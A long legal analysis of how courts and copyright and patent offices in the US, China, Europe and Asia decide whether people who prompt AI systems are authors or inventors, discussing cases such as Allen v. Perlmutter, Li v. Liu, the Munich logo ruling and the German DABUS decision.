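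### A comic book and its pictures

Kris Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made its pictures with Midjourney, which generates images from written descriptions called prompts. Kashtanova applied to register the copyright without mentioning Midjourney, and the U.S. Copyright Office registered it. When the office learned how the pictures were made, it began proceedings to cancel the registration. Kashtanova had worked by trial and error, using "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts", according to the office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in Allen's later case.

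In February 2023 the office replaced the registration with a narrower one. It covers the text and how Kashtanova selected the pictures and arranged them with the text on each page. It does not cover the pictures, although the office accepted that Kashtanova's edits to individual pictures might qualify. Under this ruling, others could reuse an unedited picture but could not reproduce the pages.

The following month the office issued guidance for other applicants. If a work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, the applicant must disclose it and briefly describe the human contribution. The registration covers only that contribution. The guidance compares prompts to instructions for a commissioned artist. A user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare chooses the subject and style, but the system determines the rhymes, words and structure.

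### 624 prompts

Allen's picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won first place in the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). It shows women in Victorian dresses performing opera. Allen said he had entered prompts in Midjourney at least 624 times. Each time, the system returned four images. He chose one, had Midjourney generate four variations on it, and accepted one of those. He then removed flaws in Photoshop and enlarged the picture with Midjourney's tool and a second AI program.

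His application of September 2022 named him as the only author and did not mention AI. But the picture had been in the national news, so the examiner asked about Midjourney and requested the prompts. Allen said the prompts specified things such as the subject, tone, colours, composition and era, but he refused to disclose their wording, saying that would be like explaining a magic trick.

The examiner thought Allen's later edits had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering them if he excluded the underlying Midjourney image from his claim. Allen declined. The office refused registration in December 2022 and rejected his requests for reconsideration in June and September 2023, according to the law firm McBrayer. The office refused only a claim to the whole picture, although people often describe the case as a refusal to protect a picture that took more than 600 prompts.

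### A photograph and a drawing

Ankit Sahni gave the AI app RAGHAV his own sunset photograph as well as instructions for restyling it. He applied to register the resulting image, *SURYAST*, and disclosed that RAGHAV had generated it. In December 2023 the Copyright Office's Review Board upheld the refusal to register it, finding that Sahni had too little creative control over how the app produced the image.

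Kashtanova had more success registering *Rose Enigma*, which the office accepted in March 2023. Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses by hand, then gave the drawing to an AI system and prompted it for a photorealistic "young cyborg woman" with flowers coming out of her head. The outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, the stems and the four leaves remained visible in the output. Kashtanova disclaimed the rest, including the realistic lips and the lighting, and the registration covers only the parts of the drawing that are still visible.

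The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) explains the different results by what a viewer can see. The drawing is clearly perceptible in *Rose Enigma*, but the photograph is not clearly perceptible in *SURYAST*. This is a sensible way to identify the human part of a picture, but it depends heavily on the examiner's judgment. If Sahni had set the app to apply the style weakly enough, the photograph would presumably have stayed recognisable, and he might have had a claim to that part of the picture even though he had done no more work. The refusal concerned only the restyled image and did not deny him copyright in the original photograph.

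### Why a prompt is not enough

The office drew on disputes between people who commission works and people who carry them out. In one, a charity had the idea for a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions. An appeal court left it to the trial judge to decide whether the charity was a joint author. The office reads the ruling as meaning that commissioning a work and giving detailed suggestions is not enough to make someone a joint author, because suggestions are only ideas. In another, a man assembled a set of maps and told a printer exactly how to rescale, reletter and combine them. The man was the author, because the printer only had to transcribe what the man had already worked out.

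The office concluded that prompting is closer to commissioning the sculpture. Prompts express ideas, and even a detailed prompt doesn't control how the system turns those ideas into an image. Officials illustrated this by giving Google's Gemini a prompt for a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of requests about lighting and style. The image had the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood they had asked for. The system supplied the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, which the prompt had not mentioned, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When officials ran the same prompt again, they got a very different picture.

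In the office's view, revising the prompt hundreds of times doesn't make the user an author, because effort alone earns no copyright under *Feist*. The office also compared each new prompt to "re-rolling" dice, since the user gets more images to choose from but no more control over any of them. It agreed with the Kernochan Center, a Columbia University centre on media law, that choosing one output is not a creative act in itself.

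Some respondents to the office's consultation disagreed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that someone who gives enough detail for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. A Christian publishers' association compared repeated prompting to a painter dabbing at a canvas until it looks right, but the Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared it to spinning a roulette wheel.

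The painter comparison works only if each attempt builds on the last. A painter who adds a dab keeps everything already on the canvas, while a new prompt in Midjourney in 2022 generally produced a new picture. Allen's final step is harder to dismiss as another random attempt, because the variations kept the overall style and composition of an image he had picked. But he was still choosing among complete images, and the system had supplied the composition he kept.

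### Three ways to register a work made with AI

The office left people three ways to claim copyright when they use AI. They can supply their own material that remains visible in the output, as Kashtanova did with the drawing. They can modify the output, in which case copyright covers the changes. Or they can select and arrange AI-generated material creatively, as in the comic book, in which case copyright covers the arrangement. None of these gives anyone rights in the AI-generated material on its own. A film with AI-generated special effects still gets copyright as a whole, even if the effects separately do not.

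The distinction between prompting and arranging is less clear when someone edits an image region by region. The Copyright Office described a Midjourney tool that lets a user circle part of an image, ask for something else there, such as a stream in place of a meadow trail, and then repeat the process elsewhere. It wrote that such tools, unlike prompts alone, can let the user control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the result is creative enough for copyright depends on the case, but an arrangement of only two or three elements generally isn't.

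In 2025, the US Copyright Office registered Kent Keirsey's claim to the selection and arrangement of AI-generated material in the image *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Keirsey had built up the image by having an AI system fill many separate regions.

Keirsey's case differs from Allen's because Keirsey decided where each piece would go and kept the earlier pieces while he worked on the next, and a viewer can see those decisions in the finished picture. The two outcomes can seem inconsistent because chance also affected every region Keirsey filled, and he too kept the results he liked. Allen may have used more judgment in rejecting hundreds of images, but his rejections left no arrangement in the finished picture. The distinction is defensible, but it could give an artist who has a complete scene in mind and describes it well on the first attempt less protection than someone who assembles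 a picture piece by piece without a plan.

### The two sides in *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Allen sued the office in September 2024. In August 2025 he asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, and the office responded with its own request in January 2026. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) reports that Edward Lee, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Allen, described the court as the first federal court to review the office's test for works made by prompting.

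Allen's main argument compared his work to photography. He had told the office that "the camera captures and develops the photograph" in "a literal sense", yet nobody doubts that the photographer is the author (quoted in Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection?*). In court he relied on *Sarony*, the Oscar Wilde case, which he read as making authorship depend on whether someone made creative choices about what a machine produced. He said that his prompts were such choices, and that courts have never refused a photographer copyright for lack of "sufficient control" over the result.

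The office agreed that using a machine does not rule out authorship. But it pointed out that the pose, costume and lighting in Sarony's photograph came from Sarony. Allen had asked for a tone, a style and a type of scene. The office argued that he was confusing the idea of a style with its expression. It also used against him a line from his motion, which said that he had "refined this idea over 600 times".

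Allen also argued that the picture easily passes *Feist*'s low threshold for creativity, since it won a competition. The office answered that it had found most of the creativity was not Allen's, not that the picture was uncreative. On this view, one should ask where a picture's originality came from before measuring how original it is.

According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), Allen accused the office of trying to "police a creator's methods", which the Copyright Act does not do. He said the office's test, whether a human executed the "traditional elements of authorship", had no basis in the Act and came from the Register of Copyrights' 1965 remarks. The office replied that the Register had only restated the established rule in plainer words. Allen also claimed that the test violated the Constitution. The office answered that the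 copyright clause gives powers to Congress and creates no rights for individual artists.

Allen's refusal to reveal his prompts may hurt him. In his court papers he described specific instructions, such as giving each performer a space helmet and adding an audience and a window onto the outside world. The office said that when he applied, he had not claimed that he specified the number of people, the particular dresses or the content of the background. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally considers only the information the agency had, so he may not be able to rely on new details now. The office added that even a detailed prompt would have left many major features of such a complex image unspecified.

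This case also differs from Thaler's because the office made a factual finding about how much control Midjourney gives its users, whereas nobody examined the machine in Thaler's cases. The office relied on the company's instructions and on sample prompts with their results. Midjourney advised users to keep prompts short, warned that anything they left out would be "randomized", and explained that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. In one example from the correspondence about *Zarya*, a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one with an ear missing and at least one that looked unhappy.

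Judges overturn an agency's factual findings only if the evidence does not reasonably support them, but they interpret statutes for themselves. Allen will therefore find it easier to argue that the office applied the wrong test than that it misunderstood Midjourney. The office says that even if he wins, the court could only tell it to reconsider the application, not to register the picture. McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law described it.

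### Luck in human art

A rule that denied artists copyright in whatever they did not plan would be hard to accept, because many rely on accidents. The National Law Review raises this objection to the Copyright Office's report, noting that artists often adopt small random marks as part of the work. Jackson Pollock did not decide where every drop of paint would land, and a wildlife photographer with a stationary camera does not decide when an animal will walk past.

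The office answered that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the placement of each addition, and used his own body to apply the paint. The photographer chose the location, angle and exposure. Both limited the role of chance. But the office thought that nearly all the expression in Allen's picture came from the model and the random noise from which Midjourney starts an image.

Running a prompt twice is a useful way to test how much of a picture the prompt controlled. Whatever changes between the two pictures cannot have come from the prompt, because the prompt stayed the same. If Sarony had photographed the same pose in the same light a minute later, the two portraits would have looked much alike. Midjourney's examples for the prompt "celadon owl pitcher" included twelve green owl-shaped jugs that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. The test shows what a prompt left open,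 but not whether the features that stayed the same were detailed enough to count as expression. The twelve jugs shared only the idea of a green jug shaped like an owl.

Allen relied on a court's remark about a copyist startled by thunder, which Thaler also cited. The office pointed out that the remark was not needed to decide that case, and that the copyist's own hand still made the slip. The example therefore does not establish that someone can adopt expression that came from elsewhere. Allen conceded something close to this when he wrote that choosing a shell on the beach may not make a person its owner.

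Allen's argument about consistency is stronger. The office says that even photographers do not own everything in their pictures. It cited a case in which the court held that the copyright in a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback did not cover their pose, their clothes or the church behind them. Allen can fairly ask why he must disclaim the parts he did not make when a photographer need not disclaim the church.

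The best answer is probably that anyone can see a photographer did not build a church, but nobody can tell by looking at *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* which parts came from Allen. Applicants don't have to disclaim material that is obviously not theirs. A registration creates a legal presumption that the named author made what it covers, so registering Allen's picture without a disclaimer would mislead people in a way that registering an ordinary photograph does not. This supports the disclaimer rule but doesn't settle how much Allen would have to disclaim.

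### If the system follows instructions better

The office limited its conclusion to the technology generally available in January 2025, and said that future systems might give users enough control. In its brief a year later, it excluded models released since early 2025 that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. Nothing in the record suggested that Allen's first 623 prompts had affected how Midjourney processed the 624th, so he could only accept each image or try again. A ruling on his picture may therefore have little bearing on people who use newer systems.

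The dice comparison is much weaker for step-by-step editing. If a user asks for the woman on the left to face the window and the system changes only that, the user's decisions accumulate as a painter's do. By the fiftieth request, she may have settled many of the details herself. The office seems willing to give her copyright if she circles a region and describes what should go there, so it would be odd to refuse it because she identified the same region in words.

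Following instructions more closely would not by itself change the result, however, because even a system that follows them perfectly has to supply whatever they omit. If someone asks for "a cat", the system chooses every detail, just as an excellent painter would for a client who said "paint me a cat". The user needs both a system that follows detailed instructions and a reason to give them. The office noted that some products rewrite a short prompt into a longer one before generating the image. This can produce better pictures while reducing the user's share in them.

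It is also unclear how complete the instructions must be. The map case suggests that any work left after the instructions must be mechanical, and no written description specifies every feature of a complex image. If courts applied that standard to the whole image, prompting would almost never be enough. If they applied it to each element separately, a user could own the elements she had specified in enough detail and disclaim the others. The second approach fits better with the office's treatment of *Rose Enigma*, where it protected the human part of an image without requiring human control over all of it.

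### Whose unpredictability?

In *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, the economist Joshua Gans describes asking an AI system to draw a copyright official opening a can of worms. He did not know what the system would produce, but his uncertainty is weak evidence about whether it showed any initiative.

Midjourney starts each image from a field of visual noise, like television static, which it generates from a number called a seed. It normally picks the seed at random, but a user who reuses a seed with the same prompt gets nearly the same image again. Much of the variation that makes the output look inventive therefore comes from a number the user didn't choose.

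Fixing the seed makes the system more predictable without giving the user any more control over the picture. Someone who had memorised the image that each seed produces could predict the result perfectly without having composed any of it. A watercolour painter can be unsure how the paint will spread and still be the author. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts in principle that authorship depends on how much the human controlled, not on whether anyone could have foreseen the result. Its evidence about varying outputs is relevant only so far as it shows what the user left undecided.

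A lack of human control doesn't imply that the machine was in control. Nobody asked Gemini for a human hand on the cat's newspaper, but the hand looks more like a mistake than a plan. In 1965 the Register asked whether a human or a machine had conceived the creative elements of a work, as if one of them must have. Many details of an AI-generated picture were more likely conceived by neither. A court could reject Allen's claim to such details on that ground alone, without deciding that Midjourney created anything on its own initiative.

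## 2019 to 2026: courts in China, Europe and elsewhere in Asia on human creative input

In November 2023 a court in Beijing ruled that a person who had described a picture to an AI system was the picture's author. In February 2026 a court in Munich rejected a similar claim to authorship of three logos. Both courts looked for human creative input, as the US Copyright Office does, and both knew what prompts the user had written. They disagreed about whether writing prompts counts as creating a picture or only commissioning it.

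### Two articles from 2018

In September 2018 the Beijing law firm Feilin published a study of court cases from the city's film industry. A day later a copy without the firm's name appeared on the search company Baidu's publishing platform. Feilin sued, and Baidu argued that a legal database had produced the study automatically.

The Beijing Internet Court's *Civil Judgment (2018) Jing 0491 Min Chu No. 239*, from April 2019, explains how the judges tested whether Feilin had written its own text. They had the firm's lawyer log into the database, run a search that Baidu chose and click a button called "Visualization". The database produced a report with charts and commentary. The commentary overlapped with Feilin's text on only one point, which district court had heard the most cases, and worded it differently. The judges concluded that the firm had written its text itself, and awarded it 1,000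 yuan for its losses, 560 yuan for its expenses and an apology.

The judges denied Feilin copyright in its 15 charts, reasoning that anyone who puts the same data into the same kind of chart gets the same result. The firm said it had improved the lines and colours by hand, but offered no evidence.

The case is better known for the judges' comments on the database's report. They thought it showed some originality and wrote that, "in a sense", the database had created it. But they said a work needs a natural person as its creator, and they found none. The developer had not entered the search terms, and a user who only types keywords expresses no thoughts or feelings of his own. They added that the user should still have some rights in the report because he had paid for the software and had a reason to share the results, but they did not define those rights.

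That report existed only for the judges to compare with Feilin's study, and nobody had copied it, so their remarks about it did not affect the outcome. The judges treated the text as original even though it had no author, which the European test of originality hardly allows.

Eight months later, a district court in Shenzhen held that copyright protected an article that was certainly produced by software. Tencent's Dreamwriter program generated a stock market report within two minutes of the close of trading on 20 August 2018, and the company Yingxun republished it the same day. According to WIPO's summary, a team at Tencent had prepared the data, set the conditions that trigger an article, chosen the template and sample text, and trained the program to proofread.

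The court counted this preparation as part of creating the article because the team's choices were directly related to how the article expressed its content, according to China Justice Observer. The team made these choices before the article was written, while a human journalist would make them during writing, but the judges considered this time gap a normal feature of automated writing. Yingxun had to pay 1,500 yuan, China Daily reported.

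Lee (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Cases in China*, argues that the two rulings were quite similar, because both protected AI-assisted texts and credited a company as the author, although reports at the time presented one as denying copyright to AI creations and the other as granting it. The argument clearly holds for Feilin's study, but it holds for Dreamwriter's article only if the template and other settings determined most of the wording. If they did, the team resembles the designer of the British pool game Pocket Money, who drew the images and wrote the rules before anyone played. If the settings left more of the wording to the program, the team built the program and chose the article's subject, which is a weaker claim to authorship.

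### *Li v. Liu*

The Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) was the first Chinese ruling to recognise copyright in an AI-generated image. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a photographic portrait of a woman at dusk, then posted it. Liu used the picture to illustrate a poem online, without the watermark that identified Li's account.

Li gave the court a video that re-created the process. Li first downloaded two models that other users had shared, one for Asian faces and one for women in traditional Chinese dress. Li then used a prompt that listed features such as "dreamy black eyes", reddish-brown plaits, film grain and the light of the "golden hour" before sunset. A second list contained things to avoid, including cartoons, blurring and missing fingers. Li wrote the part of this list about cartoons and other kinds of drawing, and copied the rest from an online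 forum.

Li also set numbers such as the picture's height, how closely the system should follow the prompt, and the seed that determines the starting noise. After generating the first image, Li produced a second by changing how strongly one of the models influenced the result, and a third by lowering the seed by one. Li then added terms such as "shy", "cool pose" and "masterpiece" to the prompt to produce the fourth image, which Liu used.

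Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (2024) says that Li selected over 150 prompts. That figure counts individual words and phrases, so it isn't comparable to Jason Allen's 624, which was his count of the times he entered a prompt. Most of Li's terms came from the copied list, which includes "bad hands" three times. Li showed the court a process in which the system ran only four times.

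Chinese law protects original "intellectual achievements" in literature, art and science. The judges found intellectual input in how Li had planned the woman's appearance, chosen and ordered the prompts, set the parameters and picked the final image. Originality requires the author's personal expression, which the judges said courts must assess case by case. They said a request shows more personal expression the more it differs from other people's requests and the more specifically it describes the picture's elements and layout. They acknowledged that the model had basically "drawn" the lines and colours, but found that Li had designed the figure through the prompts and the composition through the parameters, and that the later adjustments showed Li's own aesthetic judgment.

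The judges also relied on a demonstration during the trial, in which Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different images. They concluded that different people would produce different pictures with the same model, so the result was not "mechanical" in the way a calculation is.

The demonstration is weak evidence of personal expression. Li's second and third images differed only because Li changed the seed from 2692150200 to 2692150199, and choosing between those numbers expresses nothing personal. The prompts are much better evidence, especially those about the face, hair and light, although many photographers would want the same evening light.

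### Ruling out the machine

The judges also ruled out the model and its designers as authors. The Chinese statute recognises only natural persons, companies and other organisations as authors, so the model could not be one. Its designers had put their intellectual effort into the tool, but had not planned this picture or helped make it. In their licence, they also claimed no rights in what users generate.

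The judges then considered the comparison with commissioning an artist, which the US Copyright Office uses to argue against authorship for people who write prompts. They accepted that the painter, not the client, is normally the author, but thought an AI system was different because a painter has a will of his own and adds his own choices to the painting. They reasoned that current models have no free will and are not legal persons, so the user is working with a tool and is the only candidate for authorship.

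The model's lack of free will rules out a competing claim to authorship without establishing Li's. If Li had wished for a portrait and the wind had blown leaves into the shape of one, Li would not have been its author, even though the wind has no will. The same court had said in *Feilin* that a text could have no author. *Li v. Liu* therefore depends on the finding that Li's choices shaped the picture, and the argument about free will adds little.

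That finding faced little opposition. Liu, who was seriously ill, mainly argued that Li's ownership was uncertain, that the poem was not commercial and that AI pictures are cheap. The judges twice relied on a lack of contrary evidence. Neither side seems to have offered evidence on whether Stable Diffusion has a will, so this part of the judgment is best read as an assumption about present technology.

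The judges also gave a policy reason for the ruling. They wrote that machines have gradually taken over human work, as the camera did, and that copyright should keep encouraging people to create with the newest tools. The presiding judge gave the same reason in public, according to SCMP's *Why Chinese court's landmark decision recognising copyright AI-generated image benefits creators*. But copyright also stops other people from using a picture. If four runs of a free program are enough to earn it, the law may be rewarding people for pictures they would have made anyway.

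Li had asked for 5,000 yuan. The court awarded 500 yuan (about $70), the statutory minimum, and ordered Liu to display an apology for at least 24 hours. The judges added that people who claim copyright in such pictures should clearly disclose that they used AI, which Li had done by tagging the picture "AI illustration".

### Users without records

Later Chinese claimants have lost because they could not show how they made their pictures. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case from Zhangjiagang, in eastern China, about three images of "butterfly chairs". The court wanted clear documentation that the AI system had only assisted the user, including distinctive choices such as refining the prompts and adjusting the settings to change the first result, and the claimant did not have enough.

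The Beijing Internet Court took a similar view of a picture of a crystal cat pendant. A content creator called Zhou had posted it in a group chat while working with a technology company, which later used it in promotions. The company said the two sides had chosen the material and the prompts together. Zhou had no records from when the picture was made and tried to re-create the process during the lawsuit. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*, Zhou had used the software's image-description function, so the new prompts described the finished picture and were not the ones that had produced it. The court rejected the claim, and Zhou lost on appeal.

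Li's evidence was also a re-creation, but the court accepted it. The main difference is probably that Li still had the prompts, settings and seed needed to reproduce the disputed picture. Linklaters' *Documentation of creative processes is crucial to claim copyright in AI-generated works* reports that Zhou's attempts lacked consistency and comparability with the original process. Zhou's opponent also claimed to have shared in the creative work, whereas Liu could not say where Li's picture came from.

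The law has not formally changed since *Li v. Liu*. The Beijing court still accepts that a user can be the author of an AI-generated image and expects claimants to prove their case. In *Feilin*, the firm's name on the article was enough to create a presumption of authorship, which some working documents supported. A name on an AI-generated picture now seems to be much weaker evidence of authorship when the other side disputes it.

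Judge Wang Yanjie, commenting on the pendant case, said that the burden of proof is essentially the same for AI-generated and traditional works. But Wang added that generating a picture takes significantly less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts must look more closely at what the person did. This second point goes a little beyond proof, because judges who follow it would start by expecting less originality in AI-generated pictures.

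A painting is itself evidence that somebody made many decisions about it, but two AI-generated pictures can look equally elaborate when one user spent a week on the details and the other typed a single line. Courts therefore have a good reason to ask for records. Wang recommended that creators keep their prompts, sketches, drafts and records of what they selected. But courts may end up giving more protection to people who keep thorough records than to people who put more care into the work itself. Judges in Beijing have recognised that such evidence is not always available. In a different kind of dispute, over platforms that remove posts as AI-generated, they required the platform to give a reasonable explanation, particularly where it would be unreasonable to expect evidence of how the user created the post, according to the National Law Review.

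### China's top court leaves the question open

On 7 September 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes, but did not say whether AI-generated content can be protected by copyright. *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (An Ranran, 2026) reports that opinions on this question had differed too widely during the drafting. In a commentary, the court's officials list three requirements for a work: human creation, originality and some form of expression. They say that scholars and judges disagree about whether AI-generated content can meet them.

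Under the guidance, a natural person who uses AI to make an invention is its inventor if that person made a creative contribution to its substantive features. The court left the equivalent rule for pictures and texts to later cases. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) says the court plans to guide lower courts through reference cases and published answers to judges' questions until it has more experience.

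Lower courts continue to protect some works. Later that month Jingshi Zhibo's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026) reported that a court in Wuhan had ruled for a company that made a 47-episode drama, about an hour long in total, with the help of AI. Another company had copied the whole series within a day of its release, changed the title and added advertisements. A series like this normally involves a script, editing and a choice of scenes, so a court can find human authorship in it more easily than in a single picture.

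### Munich: three logos with complete records

The German claimant lost even though he had the records that Zhou lacked. He had used an AI system to make three logos for his website, and an acquaintance copied them. The two had been arguing about whether copyright can cover AI output, and the claimant had warned that he would sue. AG München's *Urheberrechtlicher Schutz von anhand generativer KI erstellten Erzeugnissen* (2026), a judgment of the city's local court, remarks that they seemed to be litigating partly out of academic interest. The court still heard the case because it could not rule out a real dispute.

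The claimant compared himself to a sculptor who checks the stone after every blow of the chisel. The defendant answered that a user only commissions work from an AI system and cannot control or predict the output.

The court applied the EU test of free and creative choices that reflect the author's personality. It accepted that prompting could pass this test, even when the creative influence builds up over several rounds. But it required the creative elements in the prompts to "dominate" the output, so that the logo as a whole counts as the user's own original creation. Choosing one result from several was not enough. The claimant had pointed out that he paid for the premium version, but the court held that neither time nor money makes up for missing creativity.

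The logo of a laptop with a floating law book came from a two-line request for something "simple but unusual", and the court saw no creative decision in it. For the logo of an envelope in front of a columned building, the claimant had carefully written and tested a 1,700-character prompt. Most of the prompt was general, such as the request for a "modern, minimal" design, and it let the system choose among waves, rays and circles and add colours "if you deem them a good fit". The court saw no difference between this prompt and a written order to a human designer.

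The third logo, a handshake combined with a ringing bell, is the closest to Li's picture. The claimant picked one of four proposals and then asked for a series of changes. To represent diversity, he wanted darker skin on the hand in the suit sleeve and lighter skin on the other. He also asked for more delicate hands and a "more artistic" bell, and corrected mistakes such as fingers of the wrong colour. The court treated the corrections as craftsmanship and found that the other requests had only a slight influence on a design the system had produced.

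This seems right about the bell, because a person who asks for "more artistic" leaves the artistic choices to someone else. The request about the two hands is harder to judge. The claimant decided what would differ between the hands and why, but he could have given a human designer the same instructions without becoming a co-author, because they are still mostly an idea.

The requirement that the user's creativity dominate the whole output is harder to defend. Under *Infopaq*, copyright can cover as little as an eleven-word extract, which suggests that a user could own one part of a picture without dominating the rest. The requirement probably made no difference here because the court found hardly any creative choices in the instructions, but it could matter to someone who has shaped one figure in detail and left the background to the system. The court presented the requirement as its own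 view, which binds no other court because local courts are at the bottom of the German hierarchy.

### Prague and Rome

The Prague Municipal Court had reached a similar result in October 2023. The claimant had asked the image generator DALL-E for a picture of two parties signing a contract in a formal setting, showing only their hands, and a law firm had copied the picture onto its website. The court held that the picture was not a work because no natural person had created it. It thought that a prompt might at most be the unprotected theme or idea of a picture. It also found that the claimant had offered only his own statement as proof that the picture came from his prompt. Better records would have solved this problem of proof, which Zhou had also faced, but not the problem of human authorship, which the Munich claimant had also faced.

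Italy's copyright statute now explicitly requires a human author. Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, amended the statute to limit protection to works of human ingenuity, including those made with AI tools if they result from the author's own intellectual work. This rules out a claim like Thaler's, which named a machine as the author, but the law does not define how much intellectual work is enough. An Italian court hearing the Munich logo case would still have to decide whether the claimant's prompts amounted to creative work.

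### A police referral in Japan and a film in South Korea

In November 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, reported that police in Chiba had referred a man to prosecutors, accusing him of using someone else's AI-generated picture on a book cover without permission. The person who made the picture with Stable Diffusion said he had entered more than 20,000 prompts. The referral means that the police thought the picture could have copyright, but it is not a court ruling. As with Allen's 624 prompts, the number alone proves little about how much control the maker had over the picture.

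At the end of 2023, South Korea's copyright commission registered *AI Surobuin*, a film made with AI-generated images and sound, as a compilation. This protects only the human selection and arrangement, much as the US Copyright Office had done for *Zarya of the Dawn* that February.

### Similar prompts, different answers

| Case | What the user did | What the decision-maker credited | View of the machine |
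|---|---|---|---|
| *Feilin*, Beijing, 2019 (the database's report) | Typed search terms and clicked a button | No authorship, but some undefined rights for the user | It "created" the report in a sense, but cannot be an author |
| Dreamwriter, Shenzhen, 2019 | Prepared data, triggers, template and sample text | The team's choices before the article existed | It carried out the team's choices |
| *Li v. Liu*, Beijing, 2023 | Described a portrait, changed settings and prompts, chose the fourth image | The description, the adjustments and the final choice | It drew the picture but has no free will |
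| Contract picture, Prague, 2023 | Said he had entered one prompt | Nothing | It is not a natural person, so its output is not a work |
| *AI Surobuin*, South Korea, 2023 | Selected and arranged AI-generated material | The selection and arrangement | Its individual outputs get no protection |
| Cat pendant, Beijing, 2025 | Could not show the original prompts | Nothing | Using it takes much less intellectual effort than painting |
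| Handshake logo, Munich, 2026 | Described a logo, chose one of four, asked for changes | Nothing | It made the design decisions, as a hired designer would |

The best comparison is between Li's portrait and the handshake logo. Both users started with a description, asked for changes and stopped when they liked the result, and both could show the court what they had typed. Li's requests were more specific about the subject's appearance and the light, so the Munich court might have seen more creativity in them. But it would probably have seen little creativity in the word "masterpiece", a list copied from a forum, or Li's choice of the fourth image. The Beijing court would have had good reason to count the logo user's changes to the two hands as personal judgment.

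The Beijing and Munich courts treated the system's contribution differently, and better records would not remove that difference. The Beijing judges gave the user credit for choices that guided the picture, even though the model filled in nearly all the details. The Munich court asked who had made the decisions visible in the finished logo, and held against the user any he had left to the system. Neither court thought the machine could be an author. In Beijing this helped the user, because it left no rival claim to authorship. In Munich the system's design decisions still weakened the user's claim.

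## 2024 to 2026: Europe asks whether the person who set the AI to work is the inventor

After the higher courts ruled that DABUS could not be an inventor, Thaler could still name a human, most obviously himself. A board of the European Patent Office had said in 2021 that it knew of no case law against this, and Lord Kitchin had hinted at the same possibility in 2023. Between 2024 and 2026, four European tribunals ruled on his attempts to name himself. Courts in Germany and Switzerland let his applications proceed with him as the named inventor, but the High Court in London and another board of the European Patent Office did not.

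The issue in these cases shifted from the legal status of machines to what Thaler had done and whether it was enough to make him the inventor. He still maintained that DABUS had come up with the container and the beacon by itself. He wanted the offices to treat him as the inventor without having to say that he had thought of anything, so his wording mattered a great deal.

### Germany: four ways to fill in a form

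Thaler's German application, filed in October 2019, was for the container. On the form for naming the inventor he wrote "DABUS" and added that an AI had produced the invention independently. The German patent office refused the application. Before the Federal Patent Court he asked for one of four outcomes, in this order of preference:

- name DABUS as the inventor, care of Stephen Thaler;
- declare that the application needs no named inventor;
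- name Thaler, and add to the description that an AI called DABUS created the invention;
- name Thaler, "who caused the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention".

The Patent Court accepted only the last version. The president of the patent office appealed because she objected to that version too, and Thaler appealed because he preferred the others. On 11 June 2024 the German Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, dismissed both appeals.

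The judges held that only a natural person can be an inventor. In German law, someone becomes an inventor by finding a new technical solution, which is a matter of fact, but an inventor also gains the right to the patent and a personal right to recognition, and a machine can't hold either. Until 1936 Germany gave the patent to whoever applied for it, and its courts had developed a doctrine of company inventions on that basis. The doctrine lost that basis when the law began to give the right to the inventor. The judges also refused to let Thaler leave the inventor unnamed, because the statute always requires a name and they thought an applicant who had used AI could reasonably be expected to supply one.

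That left the two versions that named Thaler. In the version that added a sentence to the description, the form itself was in order, but the judges read it together with the description. They could not tell whether Thaler was mentioning a tool he had used or denying that he was the inventor. They also objected on procedural grounds, because German law allows few changes to a description before the applicant requests a full examination.

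The court accepted the version with "caused" because it presented DABUS as the means Thaler had used. The judges considered the extra words legally irrelevant and thought the office could ignore them when it recorded his name. They therefore held that Thaler had properly named an inventor, without examining whether he was one. The office doesn't check that either, and anyone who claims to be the true inventor can demand the application and a correction of the name in separate proceedings.

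### Why the German judges expected to find a human

Thaler had objected that applicants must tell the truth, and that he could not truthfully name a human if a machine had done the inventing. In response, the judges applied the existing German rules on joint inventors. Under those rules, a person's contribution does not have to be inventive by itself. Courts exclude it only if it made no difference to the overall success, and so was inessential to the solution, or if the person made it on someone else's instructions. The judges reasoned that when people use AI, it is enough that a human contribution significantly influenced the overall success, even if the applicant believes that the machine did most of the work.

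The court did not require the human influence to be inventive, but it did require it to be *wesentlich*, which means significant or essential. Some readers have taken the requirement to be looser than that. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Germany AI cannot be named as inventor* describes the necessary influence as neither inventive nor substantial.

The German judges thought that such a contribution could be found because, on current scientific knowledge, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. This was a general claim about technology, and they made no such finding about DABUS itself. They cited law journal articles and a 2019 study of AI inventorship, and decided the case without a hearing. The British judges had assumed that DABUS worked alone, while the German judges assumed that no AI system does, so the two courts reached different results without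 examining the machine.

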